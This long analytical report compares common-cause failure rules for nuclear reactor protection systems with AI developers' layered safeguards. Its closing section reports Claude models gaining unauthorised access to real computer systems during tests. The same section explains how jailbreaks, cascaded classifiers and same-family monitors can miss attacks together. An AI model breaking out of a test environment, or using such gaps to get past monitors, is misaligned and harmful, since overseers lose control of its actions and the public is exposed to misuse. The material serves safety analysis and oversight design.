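A protection system has far too many possible input sequences for anyone to test them all. The NRC's staff therefore do not accept that good design and testing have removed every defect, and they want to know what else would protect the plant.

Their other argument concerns probability. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a request to the commissioners, the NRC's most senior staff official wrote that experience was too limited to estimate how often these failures occur (Dorman, 2022). For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not approve a calculation that relied on design techniques to lower the probability of a common-cause failure.

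Such an estimate is far away because real demands are rare. American reactors had about 340 unplanned shutdowns from 2016 to 2023, or roughly 43 a year. Even if every American reactor ran the same protection software and every unplanned shutdown counted as a demand, it would take more than a century to collect the roughly 4,600 failure-free demands needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. EPRI's 2008 review also acknowledged that safety systems have too few demands for useful statistics.

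Data on individual components are not much better. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched a larger industry database and found 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that were potentially digital failures. The cause was unknown in 88.5% of those involving hardware and 61.2% of those involving software. The records also do not consistently show how long the equipment had run or how often the plant had needed it to operate, so analysts can't calculate failure rates from them.

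Without such data, experts disagree widely about the beta factor, the share of failures that come from a common cause. In 2024 EPRI proposed a general value of 0.05 for digital components, provided that the applicant has good controls on design errors and models known dependencies separately. Nordic analysts often use 1.0 for identical software modules, which means that if one fails, they all do. The choice can largely determine the calculated risk of failure. In a study of a digital system that starts emergency coolant injection, described by the NRC, raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the estimated chance that the system would be unavailable from 1.7 to 19 in a million.

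Some critics think the guidance is too narrow as well as too demanding. Ken Scarola, an engineer who commented on a 2020 draft, argued that it overemphasized software defects and could distract reviewers from more likely problems, such as a random failure in a processor or network that several functions share. He cited the Boeing 737 Max as evidence that a mistake in the design of a whole system is much more likely than one in the software alone. In the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, the staff agreed that these problems can lead to common-cause failures but replied that other guidance covers them. The operating record supports Scarola's priorities, since many of the worst events came from hardware, settings and human mistakes.

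### From the 1993 policy to Revision 8

The argument over how detailed the rules should be began with the first policy. In 1993 the staff proposed precise requirements for the manual controls that would back up a digital system. The commissioners called part of the text "highly prescriptive and detailed" and approved the details only as general guidance, to be applied case by case. The Nuclear Energy Institute was still quoting that passage to the staff thirty years later.

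In 1997 the National Research Council committee that criticised "nameplate" diversity agreed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the main point and recommended that it keep assuming that common-cause software failure is credible. The Branch Technical Position also dates from 1997.

The NRC made its first large concession in May 2018, for less important equipment. New guidance explained how plants could use a qualitative assessment to decide whether certain digital upgrades needed a licence amendment. The guidance did not cover wholesale replacement of the systems that trip the reactor and start emergency cooling. In September 2018 the NRC's staff told the commissioners that the 1993 policy was still appropriate, but that the amount of analysis should depend on a system's importance to safety.

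Revision 8 of the Branch Technical Position put that principle into practice in January 2021. Five people and organisations had commented on the draft, and one sent an extra letter answering another's comments. The staff accepted several technical points. For example, they restored a passage about partial failures after Scarola pointed out that a partial failure could keep a backup from starting. They also agreed that a defect in a block of software can affect every function that uses it.

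But the staff refused to define "adequate diversity", to give reviewers and designers flexibility. They also kept the stricter radiation limit for expected disturbances. Scarola had argued that a disturbance combined with a common-cause failure is so improbable that it should have the same limit as an accident, and that precise dose calculations were a needless burden. The NRC replied that a plant will probably experience such disturbances during its life, and that nobody had complained of the burden since the limit first appeared in 1997.

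### The 2022 request and the Commission's edits

Revision 8 still did not let an applicant use a risk calculation to avoid providing a diverse backup for its most important systems. The staff believed only the commissioners could change this, and asked them to do so in August 2022. Dorman explained in the request that digital design methods and risk models had matured. Applicants could use a bounding calculation, which does not require estimating how often software fails.

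The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to extend the risk-informed approach to point 4 of the policy, which requires separate displays and manual controls in the main control room. The staff refused. Dorman explained that without those controls, operators could not take over the critical safety functions when the digital system failed. An applicant with a good case could still ask for an exemption.

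The commissioners approved the request in May 2023 but edited the text. The table compares Dorman's proposal with the policy that the NRC adopted.

| Subject | Staff's proposal, 2022 | Commission's policy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of analysis | Best-estimate methods or a risk-informed approach | Either one, or both together |
| What the assessment has to establish | It "may demonstrate" that the plant can prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not risk significant | It "must demonstrate" one of these |
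| Functions that need separate controls | "Critical safety functions" | "Risk-informed critical safety functions" |
| Alternatives to the separate controls | An exemption from the regulations or an approved alternative to them | The applicant may propose another approach if the plant has "a commensurate level of safety" |
| Examples of guidance on risk | A guide for changes to licensed plants | The same guide, plus one for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant |

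The commissioners' edits gave the industry much of what the staff had refused on point 4. An applicant no longer needed an exemption from the policy to propose a different arrangement, although it still had to satisfy the underlying regulations. But the commissioners also changed "may" to "must", which made clear that the applicant has to resolve each postulated failure.

### The argument over Revision 9

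The staff published a draft of Revision 9 in October 2023 to put the new policy into effect. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the only organisation to comment, sent more than 25 numbered comments. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* records the staff's answers.

The most important disagreement was again about probability. The draft steered applicants towards assuming that the common-cause failure was certain or very likely. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that risk models already contain pessimistic assumptions about fires, and that adding another could distort the results. It wanted to let applicants use a justified best estimate. The staff answered that the available data could not support one. They pointed out that reviewers could accept a conservative value below 1 if the applicant justified it, and they did not rule out accepting best estimates after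 more experience.

The trade association also wanted the guidance to cover only the most important safety systems. The NRC refused because the commissioners' policy applied to digital control systems in general. The staff also would not list conditions under which a one-way data link needs no analysis. A one-way link stops the receiving system from sending a fault back, but it can still carry wrong information, and the staff did not think they could write conditions that would suit every design.

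The NRC staff changed other passages in the industry's favor. The draft had told reviewers to confirm independently that an applicant's hazard analysis was "correct and complete". The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that this went beyond reasonable assurance, the NRC's usual standard, and the staff revised the passage. The staff also changed a statement that backup controls outside the main control room could never satisfy point 4, after the institute complained that the statement contradicted the commissioners' decision. They added the watchdog timer as an example of an acceptable alternative to diversity. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had suggested such a device in an August 2014 letter, almost ten years before Revision 9 came out.

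The institute complained that the whole document was hard to follow because it mixed instructions for different kinds of reactors, reviewers and methods. The staff added a diagram and made the terminology more consistent, but replied that they had written the document for NRC reviewers, not applicants. This answer overlooked that applicants have to design their systems and gather evidence years before a review, so they need to know in advance what the reviewer will accept.

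### Where the guidance stands in December 2026

Revision 9, issued in May 2024, is the latest version of the guidance. In 2022 the staff had promised to inform the commissioners if future experience allowed the probability of these failures to be estimated with confidence. The NRC study of June 2026 shows that such estimates are not yet possible. It recommends that plants record the operating hours and demands of their digital components, which would at least make it possible to calculate hardware failure rates. Data on common-cause software failures will take longer to accumulate because the failures are rare.

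A larger change may come from an order President Trump issued in May 2025, which told the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, with final versions due within 18 months, and to set fixed deadlines for its decisions. The order did not change the criteria for common-cause failure. But the duty to consider such failures rests partly on a regulation that requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical", and the guidance would lose some of its legal basis if a revision weakened that requirement. Fixed deadlines would also leave less time for long reviews like the one at Limerick. Reviewers could meet such deadlines more safely if applicants knew from the start what evidence to provide.

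### What the dispute cost

The clearest drawback is that American plants kept old equipment for longer. In *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Thomas and Scarola (2018) wrote that the difficulty of qualifying digital equipment was a major impediment to replacing unreliable and obsolete analogue systems, and that common-cause failure was a particular problem. In July 2023, two months after the commissioners expanded the policy, the Nuclear Energy Institute still said, in a document in the NRC's public files, that the industry had to overcome the issue to modernise its plants and build new types of reactor.

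France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and several other countries already had complete digital protection systems in operation when Oconee became the first American plant to install one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC had given general approval to several of the digital platforms in 2000, about a decade before Oconee's installation. In 2020 a member of the public complained that France was on its fourth generation of digital controls while the United States was not even on its first. The staff answered that American plants had used digital technology in critical functions since the early 1980s. Both were partly right, because American plants had replaced individual systems with digital ones but seldom the whole protection system.

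The delay may have reduced safety as well as cost money. Dorman acknowledged in the request that digital technology improves reliability and safety, and EPRI noted anecdotal evidence that digital feedwater controls had made plants much more reliable. Event databases rarely record such successes. But it is hard to say how much of the delay the rules caused, since a utility may also postpone an upgrade because it is expensive or the old equipment still works.

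The presumption of common-cause failure has had benefits that the industry tends to leave out of its complaints. Because of it, the APR1400's engineers discovered that their existing backups were too slow, which an operating record with no software failures would not have revealed. A strict rule like this also imposes a burden that applicants can plan for, such as an extra analysis or a backup system.

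Unclear rules are harder to justify, because the NRC could have explained much earlier which alternatives to diversity it would consider, without first settling how often software fails. The uncertainty even affected designs, as applicants tended to choose the kind of diversity for which they could best predict the NRC's response. With clearer criteria, they could have chosen the kind most likely to prevent a joint failure.

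## What happened when European regulators rejected an independence claim?

On 2 November 2009 the nuclear regulators of Britain, France and Finland jointly objected to the control and protection systems of the EPR, a pressurised-water reactor designed by the French company AREVA. Finland and France were each building one, and AREVA and the French utility EDF were seeking approval for a British version. The French regulator, ASN, published the regulators' *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), which stated that a safety system should not fail together with the control system whose failures it protects against. The original design broke this principle because it had "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity between the control and safety systems".

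Each regulator had reached this view in its own review. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reports that the Finnish regulator, STUK, first raised queries in December 2008. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warned in April 2009 that the problem could prevent approval, and ASN put questions to EDF in October. AREVA answered the joint statement by pointing out that nobody had questioned the EPR's actual safety, but the companies had already agreed to change the design.

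### One reactor, two digital platforms

The EPR's main control and protection systems ran on two digital platforms, families of equipment that come with their own basic software. ASN describes Teleperm XS as a platform made specifically for the nuclear industry and SPPA-T2000 as a conventional industrial system. Each platform served both control and protection:

| System | Platform | Main job |
|---|---|---|
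| Protection system | Teleperm XS | Shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling |
| Reactor control, surveillance and limitation system | Teleperm XS | Controls the reactor in normal operation |
| Safety automation system | SPPA-T2000 | Backs up the protection system and helps bring the plant to a safe state after an accident |
| Process automation system | SPPA-T2000 | Controls the rest of the plant in normal operation |
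| Process information and control system | SPPA-T2000 | Gives operators their main screens and controls |

EDF and AREVA claimed that the protection system would fail on one demand in 100,000, the SPPA-T2000 backup on one in 10,000, and both together on one in a billion, the product of the two figures. The regulator, HSE, judged in a letter to the companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), that the separate figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". HSE also noted that one company had originally developed both platforms and that, as far as it knew, SPPA-T2000 did not follow the nuclear standards for protection systems.

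### British limits on reliability claims

British reviewers limit how reliable an applicant may claim a computer-based system to be, however good its calculations look. The limit depends on the system's class, from Class 1 for the equipment most important to safety down to Class 3. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over HSE's nuclear work in 2011, applied these limits in ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013):

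| Class of system | Lowest failure probability an applicant may claim, per demand or per year |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Class 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Class 3 | 1 in 10 |

The companies' claim for the protection system was therefore ten times better than the limit for Class 1, the highest class. HSE treated SPPA-T2000 as a Class 2 or 3 platform, but the companies' claim for it was at the limit of what even a Class 1 system could justify.

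The limit of one in 10,000 also has support outside Britain. HSE's letter cited international standards, guidelines from ASN's own advisory group, and a common position on safety-critical software by seven European regulators and technical organisations. British reviewers also drew on the common position to choose which kinds of diversity to examine, and took from it their definition of an argument, which requires an applicant to set out its evidence and explain how that evidence supports the claim. The American guidance also requires a reasoned case for diversity, but has no comparable table of reliability limits.

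A claim within the limit still needs evidence. The applicant has to show "production excellence", meaning it followed good standards and procedures when it built the system. It also has to arrange independent checks of the finished software, including statistical testing, in which testers run the system on a large random sample of the demands it might face.

ONR disagreed with EDF and AREVA about the size of that sample. In its *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), ONR expected 50,000 tests for a claim of one failure in 10,000, but the companies had committed to only 5,000. About 46,000 tests without a failure would support the claim with 99% confidence, while 5,000 would support a claim of only about one in 1,000. The companies offered to investigate running 50,000 tests on a simulator, but ONR still expected that number on representative hardware.

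HSE compared the EPR with Sizewell B, a British pressurised-water reactor that has two protection systems. The primary system is computerised, and the secondary one uses laddics, magnetic devices that perform logic without software. The claimed failure rate was one in 10,000 demands for the primary system alone and, for the most frequent faults, one in ten million for both together. EDF and AREVA were claiming a rate a hundred times lower than that for the EPR's two systems, even though both were computer-based.

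The companies could not solve the problem just by making weaker claims. When they recalculated the plant's risk with less demanding figures, they found little margin. Credible figures would have brought the estimated risk close to or above British regulators' basic limits. The design therefore needed either another means of protection or better evidence than anyone knew how to produce.

### The connections that undermined the claim

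HSE's first concern was the signals going into the protection system. Under British practice, a safety system may send information to less important systems but may not receive commands from them. In the EPR, less important systems could send signals that permitted, blocked or reset protective functions. A fault in an ordinary control system might therefore stop the protection system from acting, even if the protection system had no defect.

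Regulators were also concerned about shared platforms. The protection system and the main reactor controls both ran on Teleperm XS, so one defect in the platform could disturb the reactor and disable the system that should respond. SPPA-T2000 posed a similar problem because it ran both the plant's normal controls and the backup protection. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* concluded that the failure of one platform might remove more than one level of defence.

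Operators could not easily make up for such a failure. The control room had no Class 1 displays or manual controls, and manual commands to shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling appeared to pass through a Class 3 system. If that system had caused the accident, the operators might have lost their means of responding to it.

The claim failed because of how the designers had connected the systems and what those systems had in common. HSE did not need to find a bug to raise any of these objections. The regulators involved later reported no significant problems with the Teleperm XS platform itself. Their findings appear in *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), from MDEP, an international programme in which regulators share their reviews of new reactors.

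### The British redesign

HSE suggested a backup built from hardware without software. It pointed out that Sizewell B, the Finnish EPR and another reactor design, the AP1000, all had one, which made it hard to argue that such a backup was impractical. By November 2009 EDF and AREVA had committed to the following changes:

| Feature | Original British design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed failures of Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
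| Claimed failures of SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | None | Added, with a claim of 1 in 1,000 |
| Communication between the protection system and less important systems | Both directions | Outward only, with any exceptions justified individually |
| Class 1 displays and manual controls | None | Added |

The non-computerised safety system has four channels and acts when any two of them trigger. It can start some protective actions automatically, and it gives operators the controls they need after the first 30 minutes. Wires connect the manual controls directly to the switchgear that powers the pumps and valves, so manual commands do not pass through either digital platform. The system has some computerised parts, but they only raise alarms and record data. The system's supplier, AREVA TA, belonged to the same group as the reactor's designer, but ONR's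 reviewers were more interested in whether the technology was different than in the shared ownership.

Multiplying the three new figures gives one failure in a billion, the same as before, but the claims for the two computer-based protection systems were now within the British limits. Those limits do not apply to the third system, which performs its safety functions without software. The multiplication still assumed that the three systems would fail independently, so ONR asked the companies to justify the figures in combination as well as separately.

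### Shared parts inside different systems

In the review of that justification, ONR found that Teleperm XS and the newer version of SPPA-T2000 contained some of the same hardware and software components. The companies agreed to replace a piece of built-in software in Teleperm XS and a chip that controls communications in SPPA-T2000. They also ruled out using two other components in SPPA-T2000. A reviewer who had compared only the makers' descriptions of the two platforms might have missed the shared components.

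For many protective actions, all the safety systems relied on sensors measuring the same quantity, so they shared a dependency before any signal reached a computer. In most of these cases, the companies said no other suitable quantity existed. They agreed to use sensors that work on different physical principles where practicable, as Sizewell B does for pressure.

The companies also proposed one group of sensors for the protection system and another for the two backups to share. They would claim a probability no lower than one in 100 million that two different groups would fail together. That is ten times the one in a billion found by multiplying the three systems' figures, so sensor failures alone could prevent the design from achieving the lower figure. ONR left the companies to confirm with detailed calculations that the arrangement was good enough. If it was not, they would have to consider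 a third group of sensors.

Even deliberate diversity could fail because of where engineers placed the equipment. The companies proposed two types of signal-processing module, in some cases putting one type in two of the four channels and the other type in the other two. If a defect disabled both channels with the first type while technicians had a third channel out of service, only one channel would be left, and the voting logic needs two. ONR noticed this problem, and the companies rearranged the modules.

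EDF and AREVA first argued that the operators' screens could not harm the safety automation system because the two were physically separate, electrically isolated and separately powered. ONR replied that these measures would not stop the safety system from acting on a wrong command that arrived in a valid form. The companies then analysed seven kinds of faulty command and concluded that nearly all would affect at most one of the plant's four divisions. They left the exception, a grouped command that could reach all four at once, for later analysis.

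ONR closed the original issue in November 2010. In its final report on these systems, published in March 2013, ONR judged the general design suitable for construction in Britain but deferred much of the evidence. The detailed design of the non-computerised system did not yet exist, so nobody could fully demonstrate that it was diverse from the other two. ONR recorded this demonstration as work that the operator had to complete before the safety equipment arrived at the site. The project could therefore continue without ONR treating a promise of independence as proof, but any problem found later would be more expensive to fix.

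### What France and Finland accepted

The three regulators had said in 2009 that their solutions might differ, and they did. In France the main concern was the SPPA-T2000 platform. ASN (2010) explained that its safety had not been demonstrated, and that ASN had asked EDF to modify one of the reactor's platforms. AREVA proposed changes to the architecture, and ASN withdrew its reservations in April 2012, as AREVA's *Flamanville 3* (2012) reports. The French reactor kept both digital platforms.

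Finland's reactor, Olkiluoto 3, already had a hardware backup, so STUK concentrated on whether the systems were independent. *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* (World Nuclear News) reports that STUK at one stage expected "no notable change" to the planned design but asked for a clearer account of how systems that back each other up would remain independent. STUK approved the design in April 2014 but still wanted more analysis of what would happen if the system failed (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*). The project was by then about seven years late, partly because of the work of verifying the documents for its digital systems.

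The regulators later agreed on the main technical points. The 2020 paper, supported by Britain, China, Finland, France and Sweden, confirms that parts of the original design were not independent enough in their data communications. It also notes that every version of the EPR has some kind of backup, though these differ because of national rules, customers' preferences and designers' choices.

The MDEP regulators warned against assuming that an extra system, as in the British solution, always makes a plant safer. Experience with safety systems suggests that common-cause faults come mainly from mistakes in maintenance or calibration, and an extra system gives staff more equipment to maintain and calibrate. The regulators supported backups only if the whole design remained manageable.

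The joint refusal was effective partly because the regulators objected to specific problems that the engineers could fix, such as a particular incoming signal or a missing manual control. A general complaint that the reliability figures were too optimistic might have produced only a longer report defending them. ONR later drew on this experience when it reviewed another reactor design, the UK ABWR, and planned to examine early on the independence of the design teams and the hardwired secondary protection system.

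### When one channel may be free of faults

The British preference for a simple backup has some support in probability theory. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, two computer scientists, studied a complex safety channel paired with one simple enough that it might contain no design faults at all. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), they showed that:

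P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

Here A is the complex channel and B the simple one. "Imperfect" means that B contains a fault that would make it fail on at least one demand it could meet. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the two channels can't fail together, because B never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The chance of a joint failure is then the chance that B is imperfect, multiplied by the chance that A fails given that B is imperfect.
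3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If we already know how often A fails, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. We can therefore multiply the two original probabilities.

The theorem avoids the problem with multiplying two failure rates because it holds even when the channels' failures overlap as much as possible, regardless of which inputs are hard.

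Suppose A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most one in ten million, the figure claimed for Sizewell B's two systems. If B has a one in ten chance of being imperfect, the bound rises to one in 100,000.

The result holds only if each channel can make the plant safe alone and a fault in A cannot disable B through a connection or shared part. B must also be perfect in relation to what the plant needs, so a program that exactly follows a mistaken specification does not qualify. Engineers have to account for random hardware failures separately, because even a perfect design can fail when its parts wear out.

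The theorem also treats the two probabilities as known, when in practice an assessor is uncertain about both. The same mistake might make both figures worse. Imagine a 1% chance that the engineers have misunderstood an accident, in which case A fails once in 100 demands and B is certainly imperfect. Otherwise the figures are as before. The bound then becomes:

0.01 × (0.01 × 1) + 0.99 × (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

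The chance that both channels fail is then one in 10,000, a thousand times worse than one in ten million, and almost all of it comes from the possible misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby proposed a cautious way to handle doubts like this. The assessor estimates the chance of a shared mistake, assumes that both channels would then fail, and adds that chance to the product of the two channels' failure probabilities. A claim of one in ten million would therefore require near certainty that the engineers had made no such mistake.

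The probability that B is imperfect is also hard to justify. Few devices are simple enough to test exhaustively, and lesser tests cannot show that B has no faults. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. An assessor could use the record of similar designs, but would need about 4,600 of them, all faultless, to be 99% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is imperfect. No reactor supplier has such a record, so the probability has to come largely from expert judgement.

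The theorem does not by itself justify multiplying the figures for the British EPR, because the one in 1,000 claimed for its non-computerised backup is the chance of failure on a demand, and the theorem requires the chance that the design contains any fault. To use the theorem, EDF and AREVA would have to argue that the backup is probably faultless. That is easier to argue for a simple system, since engineers may be able to examine its whole design and test it much more completely than a large program.

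## What do AI developers claim, and what do the rules make them show?

EDF and AREVA told the British regulator how often two of their systems would fail together, so the regulator had a specific figure it could reject. AI developers seldom give such a figure, and current rules allow them to omit it. They describe several layers of safeguards, publish tests of some of them, and leave readers to infer how much protection the layers provide together.

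### What four developers say about their layers

After its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic described its better monitoring, hardened test environments and stricter terms for outside partners as part of a "defense-in-depth" approach, a nuclear term. A 2025 safeguards plan from Anthropic lists classifiers that block answers in real time and stronger ones that look afterwards for jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get past a model's safeguards. The plan also discloses that some users can reach models without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic does not claim in either statement that these layers fail independently.

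Anthropic has also published results for two safeguards working together. In one test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model that had only its built-in safety training. Adding the first version of the company's classifiers cut this to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. The 4.4% is a joint miss rate for those attacks, so there is no need to estimate it by multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates. The classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that had beaten the training (4.4 ÷ 86). To tell whether the two safeguards are independent, a reader would also need to know how often the classifiers missed the other 14% of attacks, which the model resisted without help. A much lower miss rate there would mean that the same attacks tend to defeat both safeguards.

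In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers report a harder test of the next version, with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This test again covered the whole system, and an attack that obtained seven detailed answers would not have counted as a success.

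The new design also has a dependency that a list of its layers wouldn't show. Its first stage is a probe that reads the internal activity of the model it guards, and only exchanges the probe flags as suspicious go on to a stronger classifier. If a disguised request doesn't register as dangerous inside the model, the safety training and the probe may both miss it, in which case it never reaches the stronger classifier.

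Two stages arranged like this block an exchange only if both flag it, so neither can catch what the other misses. Suppose each stage misses 1% of the dangerous exchanges it sees. The first stage lets 1% through, and the second lets through 1% of the remaining 99%, so the pair misses 1.99%. A reader who took them for two independent barriers would expect 0.01%. Developers have good reason to use this arrangement, because it costs less and blocks fewer harmless requests, but for this purpose the two stages count as one safeguard.

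OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. According to its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, a fast classifier picks out content about biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether to block it.

An earlier OpenAI system card, from April 2025, contains the most useful kind of evidence. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological information from the o3 and o4-mini models, and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI ran its monitor on those conversations, and it would have missed four, or 1.3%. This is the monitor's miss rate on cases the model had already handled badly, which is the second factor in the joint miss rate. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not cover attackers who change tactics after the monitor blocks them.

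The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists safety training, filtering and responses to misuse as possible safeguards. The company commits to writing a safety case if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and an internal body must accept the case before general release. Under the framework, the company decides how the case should deal with safeguards that fail together.

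The fourth developer, xAI, set a limit in its August 2025 risk management framework that its system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Because the limit covers the whole system, xAI can check it without assuming that its safeguards are independent, if it tests them together. But the model card for Grok 4 reports the model's refusals and the input filter's misses separately, so readers can't tell how often a request gets past both.

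### Who tests the layers, and with which models

Outsiders have tested some of these safeguards. Anthropic had two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, evaluate several versions of its classifiers before releasing models such as Claude Opus 4. It also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks.

Automated attacks can now test safeguards more rigorously than human attackers do. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounty hunters who attacked its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A safeguard that has only withstood human attacks may therefore be weaker than it appears.

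Developers seldom explain how far their safeguards share a base model or training data. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, gives more detail than most about shared base models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises how the company monitors Claude models that work inside it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 read samples of that work, and Opus 4.8 reviews changes to the company's code. A second stage then filters the alarms before they reach people, who examine about 50 cases a week. This stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the true ones.

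Versions of Claude are therefore guarding other versions of Claude. This doesn't prove that they share blind spots, but a nuclear reviewer who learned that a controller and its backup came from one product line would ask for evidence that they differed enough. The next section reports what researchers have found by measuring such pairs of models.

Anthropic had a Claude model review the Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and that the review took 24 minutes. The model pointed out its own conflict of interest and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism. However, a reviewer from the same family as the models under review is a poor check on anything that family tends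 to overlook.

### One setting that disabled two safeguards

The August report also describes a clear common-cause failure. Anthropic pays contractors through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

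The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the classifier's blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a human reviewer. One setting therefore removed two safeguards that had looked separate, and without the review, nobody noticed that the blocking was off. A third safeguard, the vendors' screening of their staff, was also weak. Anthropic concluded that someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

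After Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of every conversation. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but wrote that finding it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

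No test of the classifiers would have revealed the problem, because they worked wherever they ran. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not cover the contractor platforms. It rated the risk very low, and the company has since raised that rating to low.

In another incident, Claude models broke into real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that their cybersecurity safeguards had been deliberately removed so that evaluators could measure what the models could do. A second safeguard, a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, failed because a partner had misconfigured it. According to Mowshowitz, models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when incidents at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

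### What the rules ask for

None of the four main sets of rules and commitments requires evidence about common-cause failure, and none makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

| Rule | What a developer must produce | Closest it comes to common-cause failure | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | A safety framework, and a report on each model that justifies accepting its risks | The developer must allow a margin for uncertainty about its safeguards and state when its justification would no longer hold | The European Commission's AI Office |
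| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | The framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess its safeguards | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | No specific provision | The state's attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
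| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor assesses whether the controls are working | The auditor and the board committee |

The EU Code gives a regulator the strongest basis for checking whether safeguards are independent. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer whose justification depends on two safeguards failing independently should arguably state that as a condition, because the justification wouldn't hold without it. The AI Office could then ask for the evidence. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but it doesn't require them to test the safeguards together. A developer could satisfy its wording with a separate result for each safeguard.

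The California law relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer decides what goes in its framework, publishes it and must then follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could in principle cover a developer that called its safeguards independent after testing them only one at a time. But it also gives developers a reason to describe their safeguards vaguely, since a list of safeguards is hard to prove false. New York's law takes the same approach.

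The White House Accord is the newest of the four. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord's terms similarly.

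On December 3 the White House announced that, to put the Accord into practice, the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Reuters reports that minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Whoever writes the standards could still include a test of safeguards in combination.

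Without such a test, an auditor could confirm that every control works but miss how they could fail together. The Accord's own layers could also share a weakness, because the internal team, the auditor and the board committee may all depend on the company's logs. If so, all three would have seen nothing wrong during the eleven months when Anthropic's contractor platforms did not log flagged traffic.

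### How a safety case would carry the claim

Developers need to present an independence claim in a way that lets a reviewer find its weak points. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it does so, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Like a nuclear regulator, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case.

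Suppose the objective is that no more than one dangerous request in 10,000 gets a harmful answer. The developer might argue for it with three claims:

1. The model's safety training misses at most 1% of dangerous requests.
2. The classifier misses at most 1% of the requests that the safety training has missed.
3. Both safeguards operate on every route by which anyone can reach the model.

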